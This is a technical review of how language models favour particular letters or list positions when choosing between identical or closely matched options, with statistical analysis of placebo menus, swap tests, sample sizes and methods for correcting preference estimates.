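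In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) used both measures on Laya, a small model that scores each place in a list instead of writing out a letter. They gave it options with identical descriptions and assigned the letters to places at random. With three options, the distance for places was 0.060 and the ratio was 1.3. With twelve, the distance was 0.216 and the ratio was 4.9. The most favoured of the twelve places received 18% of the probability and the least favoured 4%, where an equal share would be 8.3%. The distance for letters, which they calculated separately, was 0.125 with twelve options.

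Neither comparison across list lengths is quite fair. The largest possible distance for K options is 1 − 1/K, or 0.67 for three and 0.92 for twelve, and a longer list is more likely to contain an extreme position. Khan and L also averaged the probabilities before calculating the distance, so opposite leanings on different questions cancel out, whereas those leanings still count in Buchanan and Foster's average R.

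Sampling error is worse with twelve options than with two. By de Moivre's formula, a chooser that is equally likely to pick any of the twelve places will show an average distance of 0.30 over 20 answers, which is more than Laya's. About two of the places will receive no answers, which makes the ratio infinite. Laya avoids sampling error because it reports its probabilities directly.

### How many answers a small premium requires

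A premium of 0.2 logits produces a split of 55 to 45. One pass is enough to see it in an open-weight model's logits, but counting answers takes far longer. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of answers needed:

N = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the share expected without a premium and p₁ is the share to be detected. The constant 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real premium at 80%. With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.55, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.419, or 1.399. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 783 answers. Because answers are counted in whole numbers, a correction adds 1/0.05, or 20, for a total of 803.

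| Split to detect | Premium, in logits | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 52 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 204 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 803 |
| 52 to 48 | 0.08 | 4,954 |

Halving the lean roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Twenty answers to one placebo are almost useless for detecting a split of 55 to 45, because an exact test at the 5% level requires at least 15 answers of one letter, and a model with that split would produce such a result only about 6% of the time.

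All 803 answers can come from one prompt if the question is about that prompt. For a claim about portfolios in general, the design effect applies. If placebos had the same correlation as the prompts in *Who Gets Named*, 0.258, an experimenter who asked each one 20 times would need 237 different placebos. The 170 placebos in Buchanan and Foster's grid would be too few, because even with unlimited repeats they would be worth only 659 independent answers.

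## What tests with identical options have found

### Twelve models and 170 duplicated portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran their placebo menus in June 2026 and published an average reflexivity index for each model. The index is twice the less popular letter's share, so half of a model's average score is that letter's average share. A model that ignored the labels would score 1 if its probabilities were known exactly, and about 0.82 if the score came from 20 answers per menu. Only two of the twelve models, both small, came near that, and nine scored below 0.1.

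| Model | Basis of the score | Reflexivity index | Average share of the less popular letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.836 | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.797 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.269 | 13% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.088 | 4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 20 answers | 0.072 | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.014 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20 answers | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 answers | 0.008 | 0.4% |
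| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 20 answers | 0.000 | Below 0.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Log-probabilities | 0.000 | Below 0.03% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 0.000 | Below 0.03% |

For the sampled models, the scores can be converted back into counts. If one answer out of 20 differs from the rest, that placebo scores 0.1, which adds about 0.0006 to the average over 170 placebos, enough for the published score to round to 0.001. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score of 0.000 therefore means it never gave both letters in its valid answers to the same placebo. GPT-4o gave the less popular letter roughly 15 times in 3,400 answers, and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 120 times. The scores don't show whether a model favoured the same letter for every portfolio.

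Buchanan and Foster report that all the open-weight models except Gemma 4 preferred the first option to some degree. That statement matches the signs of the premiums they estimated from ordinary menus, so it may describe those menus and not the placebos. The difference matters for Qwen 3 8B, whose premium on ordinary menus favoured A or B depending on how they selected the menus. They make no similar statement about the five closed models.

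Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same developer. Llama 3.1 70B scored far below the 8B version, Qwen 3 14B below Qwen 3 8B, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet below Claude 4.5 Haiku, while the two OpenAI models scored about the same. This may be because some models have larger logit gaps of every kind, including those caused by real differences between portfolios. An extra percentage point of expected return shifts the logit gap by about 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B but only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B.

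Dividing each model's placebo gap by this scale gives a rough size for the premium in percentage points of return. It is about 9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 2 for Gemma 2 9B, 12 for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B, 16 for Qwen 3 8B and more than 30 for Ministral 3 8B. For Gemma 4, whose score is too close to zero to convert exactly, it is at least 7. An investor would lose this much return only if the premium stayed the same when the portfolios differed. The conversion does change the ranking, though. Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score partly because it responds weakly to everything on the menu, but its premium in points of return is larger than Gemma 2's.

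### How far the wording moves the scores

Buchanan and Foster repeated the placebo tests on the open-weight models with the compact prompt and the neutral prompt, which replaces "choose" with "select" and "Option A" with "Portfolio A".

| Model | Original wording | Compact | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.809 | 0.400 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.487 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.325 | 0.112 |
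| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.725 | 0.294 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The scores of Gemma 2 and Ministral 3 change most, and either of the other wordings reverses their order.

The neutral synonyms raise the score of Qwen 3 8B and Ministral 3 but lower it for both Llamas and Gemma 2, so an experimenter can't use one "fair" prompt for every model. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score under all three wordings, and Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 4 stay at practically zero. The ranking of the models in between changes with the wording, so a reflexivity score for one of them seems to apply only to the prompt used.

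The table may also understate the changes, because the index has no sign and so wouldn't show a switch from A to B between wordings.

### A decision model with separate letter and place effects

Khan and L tested Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters, in November 2026. Its input is the question with a special marker in front of each option. In a single pass, it computes a score at each marker and turns the scores into probabilities. Because it never writes a letter, a tendency to write "A" can't explain its choices.

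Laya's developers had already noted in a code comment that the scores of five identical options "spread by 3.59". Before any temperature adjustment, a gap of that size between two options makes one about 36 times as likely as the other.

Khan and L measured how far the model's choices were from an even split across places and, separately, across letters, with three, five and twelve identical options. They tested the original model and two variants its developers also released.

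| Version of Laya | Number of options | Distance for places | Distance for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| Original | 5 | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Original | 12 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
| Typed decisions | 3 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Typed decisions | 5 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| Typed decisions | 12 | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| Multilingual | 3 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Multilingual | 5 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Multilingual | 12 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

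The original model's choices depend on both an option's letter and its position. The two effects are about equal with three options, but position matters more with five or twelve. In the multilingual variant, the letter matters more with three or five options. Closely related models can therefore differ in whether letter or position affects their choices more.

Khan and L argue that the place effect must come from the part of Laya that reads the text, because the layers that compare the options contain no information about position. A retrained version that treats every option as starting at the same point supports this. Its place effect nearly disappeared (0.002 with three options), while its letter effect remained (0.037).

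With three, five and twelve options, the most popular position was 1.3, 1.4 and 4.9 times as likely to be chosen as the least popular. The jump at twelve is probably smaller than it looks, because Laya divides its scores by a temperature that depends on the length of the list. The temperature is about 1.76 for three to five options, which makes the probabilities more even, and 0.5 for more than ten, which makes them less even. If these are the model's ordinary outputs, the gaps between the most and least popular positions in the raw scores, before dividing by the temperature, are roughly 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

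Khan and L's gap of 0.6 for five options is also far below the developers' 3.59. Khan and L's figure is an average, so opposite leanings cancel out, while the developers' figure may come from a single question. Both can be right if the position Laya chooses most often changes from one question to another.

### Labels that the prompt calls meaningless

Satla and Nagaraj removed the descriptions. They gave the model four labels, told it that these were arbitrary identifiers with no bearing on quality, risk or reward, and asked it to choose one. In other tasks, the model ranked the labels or chose one and gave a reason. The labels were codes such as ZK and RV, ordered names such as A1 and A3, or familiar words such as "risky" and "stable". They tested 59 versions of models from several developers, with 50 requests for each combination of version, task and label set.

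A version of Cohere's Command followed a code, choosing RV in 47 of 48 usable replies and the first line only ten times. Grok 3 chose the first line in all 50 of its replies, so it picked RV only the 11 times that RV was listed first.

Overall, the choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests:

| Kind of label | Tests with uneven choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary codes | 199 of 363 | 55% |
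| Ordered names | 245 of 309 | 79% |
| Familiar words | 299 of 381 | 78% |

Ordered names and familiar words have associations that an instruction may not remove. Llama 3.1 405B chose A1 in all 50 of its replies to one set. Command R Plus chose "risky" in 47 of 49 replies, while GPT-5.5 chose "stable" in 44 of 50. In four explanations that Satla and Nagaraj inspected, Command R treated the lower number in A1 as a sign of higher priority, although it had just been told that the names meant nothing. For a model that reads names this way, the options are not equivalent, whereas two copies of a portfolio are. The arbitrary codes are the closest to a placebo menu, and they led to uneven choices in only a little over half of the tests.

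These counts show how often models lean toward a label but reveal little about how strongly. Satla and Nagaraj requested a temperature of zero, where even a tiny preference for one label can decide almost every answer. Repeated answers at that setting are also far from independent, so the usual statistical tests detect unevenness too easily. On average, the most popular label received 54% of the choices, compared with 25% under an even split, but its share could be much lower at a temperature of 1.

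In 711 tests where the models made a single choice from four lines, they picked the first line more than a quarter of the time in 266 tests and less than a quarter of the time in 211. The lower rates don't necessarily contradict the preference for first place that Buchanan and Foster found with two options, because a model that favors the third line will pick the first less often, and a two-option menu has no third line.

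### Arbitrary words

*Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (Alonso, May 2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, such as "river" and "forest", presented without labels or descriptions, and to reply with one. The audit covered 30 pairs in both orders, with ten repeats at a temperature of 0.7, and produced 48,316 usable answers.

The models chose the first word 60.4% of the time. This figure includes prompts that began with a short sentence related to one of the words, which could largely determine the choice. A mention of black coffee, for example, raised the choice of "bitter" over "sweet" from 10% to nearly 100%. Without these sentences, the models chose the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% in the swapped order. The average of the two, 67.5%, is a better estimate of the effect of position because each word comes first equally often.

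This is weaker evidence than a placebo menu provides, since the options differ in meaning. The models chose "sweet" over "bitter" about 91% of the time and "smooth" over "rough" 88%. Swapping the order balances these preferences across positions but doesn't remove them. When a model strongly prefers one word, the word's position can have little effect on the choice, so the true premium could be larger than 67.5% suggests. The models chose the more common word more often in only 19 of the 30 pairs, so word frequency, which earlier researchers suspected was behind the popularity of "A", was not a good predictor.

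The audit adds evidence about position because it contains no letters for the models to favour. The models differed widely. Over all the prompts, the small model LFM2-24B-A2B chose the first word 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 67%, and the two OpenAI models an average of 48%. Sonnet, which never gave both letters to the same placebo in Buchanan and Foster's test, therefore showed only a moderate preference for the first position when the words had meaning. This comparison is rough because the temperatures and prompts also differed. For open-weight models, changing only the hosting company could shift the first-word rate by up to about eight percentage points.

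### Placebo labels on summaries

The labels in the studies above identify an option, but a label can also make a claim about it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether such claims sway language models that act as judges. Five open-weight models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, compared two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with labels naming the supposed kind of author, with those labels swapped, or with a "placebo" badge that sounded credible but carried no information.

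With no labels and a plain prompt, the judges almost never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed one. They split their verdicts no more unevenly than about 55 to 45. This may be compatible with the one-sided choices on placebo menus, because the experimenters put the summaries in random order. If they counted wins by summary rather than by position, a strong preference for whichever came first would also produce an even split.

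Tapwal and colleagues measured a label's effect as the share of changed verdicts that moved in favour of the labelled side. For placebo badges, this share was about 1.00 in three of the five judges (Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B). The measure ignores how many verdicts changed, so a badge that moved only 1% of the verdicts, all in its favour, would still score about 1.00. They report no confidence intervals for these results.

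With the original author labels, the score was 1.00 for all five judges. If the judges were following the labels, swapping them should have moved verdicts towards the other summary, but the score was close to zero. Adding any label may have favoured the same summary, whatever the label claimed. The experiment therefore suggests that uninformative labels can affect a judge's verdict, but it's much less clear that the judges follow what the labels say.

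### Comparing the designs

The studies use "identical" in different senses, and only two of them offer the model exact copies.

| Study | What the options have in common | What still differs | Does it separate label from place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | The whole description | Letter and place, always together | No |
| Khan and L | The whole description | Letter and place, varied separately | Yes |
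| Satla and Nagaraj | No description, and an instruction that labels mean nothing | The label's associations, and place | Yes |
| Alonso | Nothing except that neither word is correct | The word's meaning, and place | Yes, for words |
| Tapwal and colleagues | Mostly the same content in other words | Wording, order and the claim on the label | No |

In these studies, models rarely split their choices evenly between identical options, and the leaning depends on the model. It appears in logits, sampled letters and written words, and even in a model that writes nothing, so it is hard to attribute to one prompt or one way of reading the answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are partial exceptions on portfolios, but the wording experiments show that an exception can disappear when the wording changes.

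Tests with identical options disagree about which position models favour. On average, the models in Alonso's audit and most of Buchanan and Foster's open-weight models favoured the first position, but Gemma 4 leaned the other way, and the 59 versions choosing among four labels avoided the first line nearly as often as they favoured it. The tests also don't settle whether models mainly follow an option's letter or its position. A researcher therefore can't reuse a correction from another model, or assume that a published preference for "the first option" applies to the model being tested.

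Averages over many models are particularly unhelpful here because opposite leanings cancel out. The leanings in Alonso's sample don't cancel completely, since the average is 67.5%, but hardly any model in it is close to that figure.

### Which models the evidence covers

Buchanan and Foster tested models that answered without reasoning first, and several were old by late 2026. Their versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from the summer of 2024. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 were much newer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they used an identifier ending in "latest", which might refer to a different model by the time someone tries to replicate the test.

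The most recent models on Satla and Nagaraj's list are three variants of GPT-5.6, each of which gave more than 2,200 usable answers out of 2,250. Some earlier reasoning models gave almost none (11 from GPT-5 and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro) because of missing replies, unsupported settings or answers in the wrong format. Alonso's audit included models that reasoned before choosing, and about 10.5 million of the 10.9 million tokens that its models produced were hidden reasoning. However, the report doesn't separate the results of those models from the rest.

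None of these five studies tests a leading model of late 2026 with identical options. The closest evidence comes from GPT-5.6 choosing among labels that themselves differ. The newer and larger models in Buchanan and Foster's sample mostly had the lowest scores, near zero, but it would be speculative to conclude that newer models in general have lost the premium, or to extrapolate those scores to systems that reason at length before answering.

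## Whether the premium carries over to options that differ

Nobody loses money when a model picks A from two copies of the same portfolio, so the premium matters in practice only if it also affects choices between portfolios that differ. An appendix table in Buchanan and Foster's paper contradicts their main text on this point. They write in the main text that the models show the bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, so it has "no economic consequence", and they refer readers to that table for details.

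### How often position decides a real choice

The table reports a swap test on the seven open-weight models, with three kinds of menu and 180 menus of each kind per model. On a dominance menu, one portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk. On a tradeoff menu, the higher return comes with a higher risk. On an iso-utility menu, the two portfolios have equal value according to the estimated utility formula.

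Each model received every menu twice, the second time with the contents of A and B swapped. A model that follows the portfolio has to change its letter, so the same letter both times means that position determined the answer. The position-determined rate is the share of pairs in which this happens.

| Kind of menu | Position-determined rate | Average content signal, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0% (0 of 1,260 pairs) | 6.1 |
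| Tradeoff | 14.0% | 4.2 |
| Iso-utility | 42.0% | 1.8 |

The content signal is the part of the log-odds gap that follows the portfolios when they change places. If a is the premium and c the content signal, the gap between A and B is a + c on the original menu and a − c on the mirrored one. Both gaps have the same sign only when a is larger than c in absolute value. A premium of one logit therefore determines the choice when the content signal is 0.5 but not when it is 4. This is enough to explain why the rate rises down the table, even if the premium is the same on all three kinds of menu.

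Other studies also find that order matters most in close decisions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that language models show the most position bias when judging answers of similar quality. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled lists of 20 options and found that the answer changed more often the less certain the model was. In at least 90% of those changes, one or both of the answers were among the model's top three, so reordering mostly switched the model between options it already ranked highly.

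The tradeoff row contradicts the statement that the bias appears only with identical portfolios. The portfolios in that row differ in both return and risk, yet the slot determined about one choice in seven. This result also weakens the claim about economic consequences, since an investor in those cases would get a safer or a riskier portfolio depending on the order of the list.

In defence of the claim, the model had only a weak preference in those cases, so its choices were little worse by its own standards. But the investor might care a great deal, because portfolios that tie in the model's preferences can differ widely in return and risk. In the earlier example, one had an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20%, and the other had an 11% return with a standard deviation of 30%. Elsewhere the paper describes the bias as arising among "nearly identical" options, which is closer to what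 the appendix reports but still too narrow if it refers to return and risk.

Rates of this size also occur outside finance. Across the 27 runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, order decided 8% to 84% of text comparisons, with a median of 40%. The rates for the four summary judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* also fall within that range.

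### What the three rates leave out

The iso-utility menus are not exact ties. Their average content signal is 1.8 logits, which corresponds to a split of about 86 to 14. In an exact tie, the signal would be zero, so any premium would decide the answer and the rate would be near 100%. The utility formula may fit the models imperfectly, or the portfolios may have tied for some models and not others, since the paper says that every model received the same menus. The 42% is therefore a rate for fairly close decisions, and a closer match would probably raise it.

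The position-determined rate also counts only complete reversals, so it understates the effect on sampled answers. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20% and a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 40%. Its estimated utility gives the better portfolio an advantage of 0.65 logits. With a premium of 0.17 for A, the model picks that portfolio 69% of the time when it is option A and 62% when it is option B. The better portfolio scores higher in both orders, so the rate does not count this pair.

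### The placebo result doesn't predict the premium on other menus

Buchanan and Foster also estimate an average premium, which they call alpha, from 680 mirrored pairs of ordinary menus (200 for Llama 3.1 8B). They don't compare it with the premium on placebos. The placebo column below comes from a separate calculation that converts their reflexivity scores into logits.

| Model | Placebo premium, size only | Alpha on ordinary menus |
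|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.86 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | At least 10.6 | −0.57 |

For most models, the premium is several times larger on placebos than on tradeoff menus. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because alpha is a signed average, so opposite leanings cancel, while the reflexivity index ignores direction. But cancellation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If Qwen 3 14B had a premium of nearly eight logits on tradeoff menus, the slot should have determined most of its choices there, but it determined only 16%.

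Exact repetition may enlarge the premium, as it did in Fitch's test with pairs of documents. But Gemma 2 has a larger premium on ordinary menus than on placebos. The placebo figure can therefore be larger or smaller than the bias in real choices.

Reflexivity scores don't predict how the models rank by position-determined rate on tradeoff menus either. Gemma 4 had the worst reflexivity score of the seven models but the lowest position-determined rate (4.4%). Gemma 2 had the second-best score but the second-highest rate (18.3%), behind Qwen 3 8B (20.0%). Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but there is no sign of one in these data.

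Gemma 4 also did well when *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. The 31B model gave nearly the same answers in both orders, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed nearly half of their decisive choices when the options changed places. Khan and L found that training can also affect the two kinds of bias differently. Fine-tuning their small decision model on shuffled options removed most of the order effects on realistic questions, but left a preference for certain positions when the options were identical.

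### The premium changes from menu to menu

Qwen 3 8B favours A on the menus chosen for statistical efficiency and B on randomly drawn ones, so it clearly doesn't add the fixed bonus to A that a single alpha implies. The standard errors are around 0.04, so chance can't account for the switch, and all ten random samples gave a negative alpha, between −1.06 and −0.92.

The efficient design tends to select menus whose options are far apart in return, risk or both, because these reveal the most about the utility formula. A random draw includes more menus with moderate differences. Qwen 3 8B may therefore favour A when the options are very different and B when they are more alike, although Buchanan and Foster don't test this directly.

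To test whether the premium varies with difficulty, the researchers sorted the random menus by how close the decision should be for the model, divided them into thirds and compared the average premium in each. The largest and smallest averages differed by 0.90 logits for Gemma 2 and 0.85 for Gemma 4, more than the size of either model's average premium on these menus (0.79 and −0.72). For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 0.07 and the average premium was 0.56, so a fixed bonus describes that model fairly well.

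Difficulty and the portfolios' place on the grid together explained between 16% and 31% of the variation in the premium. Most of the variation therefore has another source or follows a more complicated pattern than a linear fit captures.

### What the premium costs

Dividing alpha by the scale parameter kappa shows how much value a model gives up on ordinary menus to choose its favoured slot. The result is in utility points, each equivalent to one percentage point of expected return with the penalty for risk held fixed. These figures are again calculations from the published estimates:

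| Model | Reflexivity index | Premium in utility points, efficient menus | Premium in utility points, random menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score, but its premium takes the largest difference in value to overcome, although its lead on random menus is tiny. Gemma 4 has the worst score, and its premium takes the smallest difference to overcome. The score doesn't reflect this because the options on a placebo menu don't differ in value, so placebo menus can't be used to measure how strongly a model responds to value. Qwen 3 14B's premium is eight times as large as Llama 3.1 8B's in logits, but Qwen responds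 to value sixteen times as strongly, so a smaller difference overcomes it.

For two portfolios with the same standard deviation, these estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B would be equally likely to choose a 10% return listed as A and a return of nearly 16% listed as B. The gap is larger than 4.5 points because the risk penalty in the utility formula also rises with the return.

The zero in the dominance row doesn't show that position bias never affects the choice when one option is obviously better. If B offered 12% and A offered 10% at the same risk, B would dominate A, but the same estimates imply that the model would slightly favour A. The dominance menus in the swap test probably produced no reversals because their portfolios were far apart.

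Results from *PriceBench*, a benchmark in which 29 models choose between New York hotels, give a similar reason for caution about Llama 3.1 8B. The model chose the first hotel shown 88.2% of the time, so the benchmark classes it as "position-locked" and excludes it from the analysis of preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored only 0.072 on the portfolio placebos, chose the first hotel close to half the time. The benchmark used a temperature of zero, which exaggerates any leaning toward one position.

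### The price of the first slot in a shop

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the premium directly in money with a shopping experiment. They asked models to recommend one of two similar products, labelled "Left" and "Right". In most trials, one product's description included a sales message such as "Only a few left in stock". The researchers raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and balanced the order so that each product came first equally often.

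GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. When the sales message was worth less than 3% of the price, the share rose to about 65%, which fits the pattern in the portfolio swap test. The scarcity message offset a 6.1% price increase when its product came first, but only a 0.9% increase when it came second.

To put a price on the first position alone, the researchers removed the messages and offered two identical products. When the prices were equal, which makes this a placebo menu, all seven models chose the first product almost every time. The researchers then raised the first product's price until the models chose it only half the time.

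| Model | Extra price that offsets first place |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | At least 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | At least 80% |

The first slot is worth $1.30 to GPT-4o on a $130 pair of headphones, about $18 to GPT-4o mini and at least $104 to Llama 3.1 8B. The two OpenAI models had almost the same reflexivity scores on portfolios (0.009 and 0.008), so the placebo result would not have predicted the gap between them. The gap comes from how they respond to price. When one of two otherwise identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose it 1% of the time and GPT-4o mini 35%.

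These are also dominance menus, since the products differ only in price. Llama 3.1 8B chose the more expensive product about half the time at most price gaps, and 42% of the time when it cost 80% more. Because each product came first equally often, a model that always picks the first slot would choose the more expensive one half the time. Position can therefore override even an obvious price advantage if the model gives price little weight.

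The premium for a slot also depends on the instructions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated separate effects of price and position for shopping agents choosing from a longer list. From its estimates for GPT-4.1, we can calculate that being in the first slot instead of the baseline slot offset a price 2.2 times as high. Telling the agent to ignore position barely changed this figure (2.1). Telling it to ignore position and prioritise price reduced the figure to 1.2, partly because the position effect shrank but mostly because the agent became more than twice as sensitive to price.

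### Does reasoning before the answer help?

The portfolio results so far all come from models that answered immediately. Buchanan and Foster also asked four of these models to explain their reasoning before choosing, then estimated alpha again. Alpha rose in three models and changed sign in the fourth. Dividing the new estimates by each model's new kappa gives the last two columns.

| Model | Alpha, direct answer | Alpha, after reasoning | Utility points, direct answer | Utility points, after reasoning |
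|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios. Kappa rose in all four models, by only 4% in Gemma 2 but nearly fivefold in Llama 3.1 8B. The premium grew by a larger factor than kappa, so it increased in utility points as well as in logits.

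Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias, but at least part of the increase could have a simpler explanation. Once a model has written that option A is better, the next token is almost certain to be A, and the gap might be ten logits. If the model reached that conclusion in both orders for a quarter of the menus, and followed the portfolio on the rest, alpha would be about 2.5. A large alpha after reasoning could therefore come from a minority of menus with very large gaps. The position-determined rate would show whether it does, but they report that rate only for direct answers.

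Studies of questions with a correct answer mostly find that reasoning helps. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues placed the correct answer to every exam question under A, then under B, C and D, and compared the models' accuracy. Adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the gap between the best and worst placement in six of eight models. The gap fell from 8.1 percentage points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, and from 6.6 to 5.0 for Qwen 3 8B, one of the models in the portfolio test. Li, Li and colleagues describe models trained to reason at length as nearly immune. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a thinking mode also made the small Qwen 3 4B more consistent as a judge when the answers changed places.

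These results may differ from the portfolio test because the tasks differ. Reasoning about an exam question can uncover the correct answer, which strengthens the content signal until it outweighs the premium. A tradeoff menu has no correct answer, and a model can write a plausible argument for either portfolio. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on judgement calls designed to trigger well-known cognitive biases, and the reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four model families.

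However, the studies also used different models. Buchanan and Foster tested four models that have only eight or nine billion parameters and were prompted to write out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to large models trained to reason.

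## How to remove the premium from a preference estimate

Subtracting the premium measured on placebo menus from the gap on every other menu would require the fewest measurements, but it works only if the premium is the same on both kinds of menu. It differs for most of the open-weight models in the portfolio test. The safest alternative is to measure the premium separately on every menu. Other methods take fewer measurements and rely on assumptions for the rest.

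### Mirroring each menu

Suppose a model's log-odds gap between A and B is +2.0 on an ordinary menu and +0.8 on the mirrored one. As in the swap test, the first gap is the premium plus the content signal, and the second is the premium minus the content signal. The content signal is therefore half the difference between the gaps, (2.0 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.6, and the premium is half their sum, (2.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.4.

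At a temperature of zero, this model would answer A to both menus and so choose each portfolio once. Its logits show a preference of 0.6 for the portfolio that was option A in the first menu, but someone who saw only the answers could think the model was indifferent.

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses that portfolio 88.1% of the time on the original menu and 31.0% on the mirrored one. The average of these two rates is 59.5%. Averaging the logits instead removes the premium before the conversion to a probability, and gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or 64.6%.

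The two averages differ because the same change in logits moves the percentage less when the split is lopsided. Near an even split, a preference of 0.6 logits adds 14.6 points. Here the premium alone would make the model answer A 80.2% of the time. Adding 0.6 logits raises that by 7.9 points and subtracting 0.6 lowers it by 11.2, so the preference shifts the rate by about 9.5 points on average. With a premium of 5 logits, the same preference would produce an average of 50.4%.

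*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models acting as judges, proves that when there is a premium, averaging probabilities always pulls a preference towards 50% but never past it, so the favoured option stays the same. It also proves that the averaged figures generally don't fit any set of fixed values. For example, if three portfolios are each worth one logit more than the next and the premium is 1.4 logits, averaging leaves a gap of 0.66 logits between neighbours. These gaps add up to 1.32 from best to worst, but comparing best and worst directly gives 1.43. A researcher could mistake this mismatch for inconsistency in the model.

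Mirroring works even if the premium varies from menu to menu, but the premium must be the same in both orders of one menu. If the premium for A is 1.6 logits when the safer portfolio is listed first and 1.2 when the riskier one is, half the difference, 0.2 logits, is added to the content signal and looks like extra preference for the safer portfolio. The two gaps from one menu aren't enough to detect this error. A partial check is to compare three portfolios in pairs and test whether the corrected gap between the first and third equals the sum of the corrected gaps between the first and second and between the second and third, although a model with inconsistent preferences would also fail this test.

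Mirroring a single menu gives an imprecise estimate when answers are sampled. In the example above, 20 answers in each order would typically include 18 As in one order and 14 in the other. The estimated content signal is 0.67 logits with a standard error of about 0.45, which is too uncertain to rule out indifference. If all 20 answers are A in both orders, both estimated gaps are infinite and the content signal can't be estimated.

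### An order term in the choice model

A choice model can avoid this problem by estimating one premium from all the menus together. The premium enters as an intercept, alpha:

log-odds of A = alpha + kappa × (V_A − V_B)

Buchanan and Foster say in an appendix that their estimates for closed models include such an intercept, although the formula in their main text omits it. Omitting the intercept from the estimates would make kappa too small, for the same reason that averaging probabilities understates a preference. The omission would probably affect the risk aversion estimate less, because that is a ratio of two coefficients that shrink together.

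The intercept assumes the premium is the same on every menu, which describes several of the tested models poorly. Mirrored pairs limit the resulting bias. The difference in value changes sign within each pair and the premium doesn't, so in a linear regression on logits, variation in the premium between pairs doesn't affect the estimated preferences. Without mirrored pairs, a premium that happened to be larger on menus where A was the riskier portfolio would look like a taste for risk.

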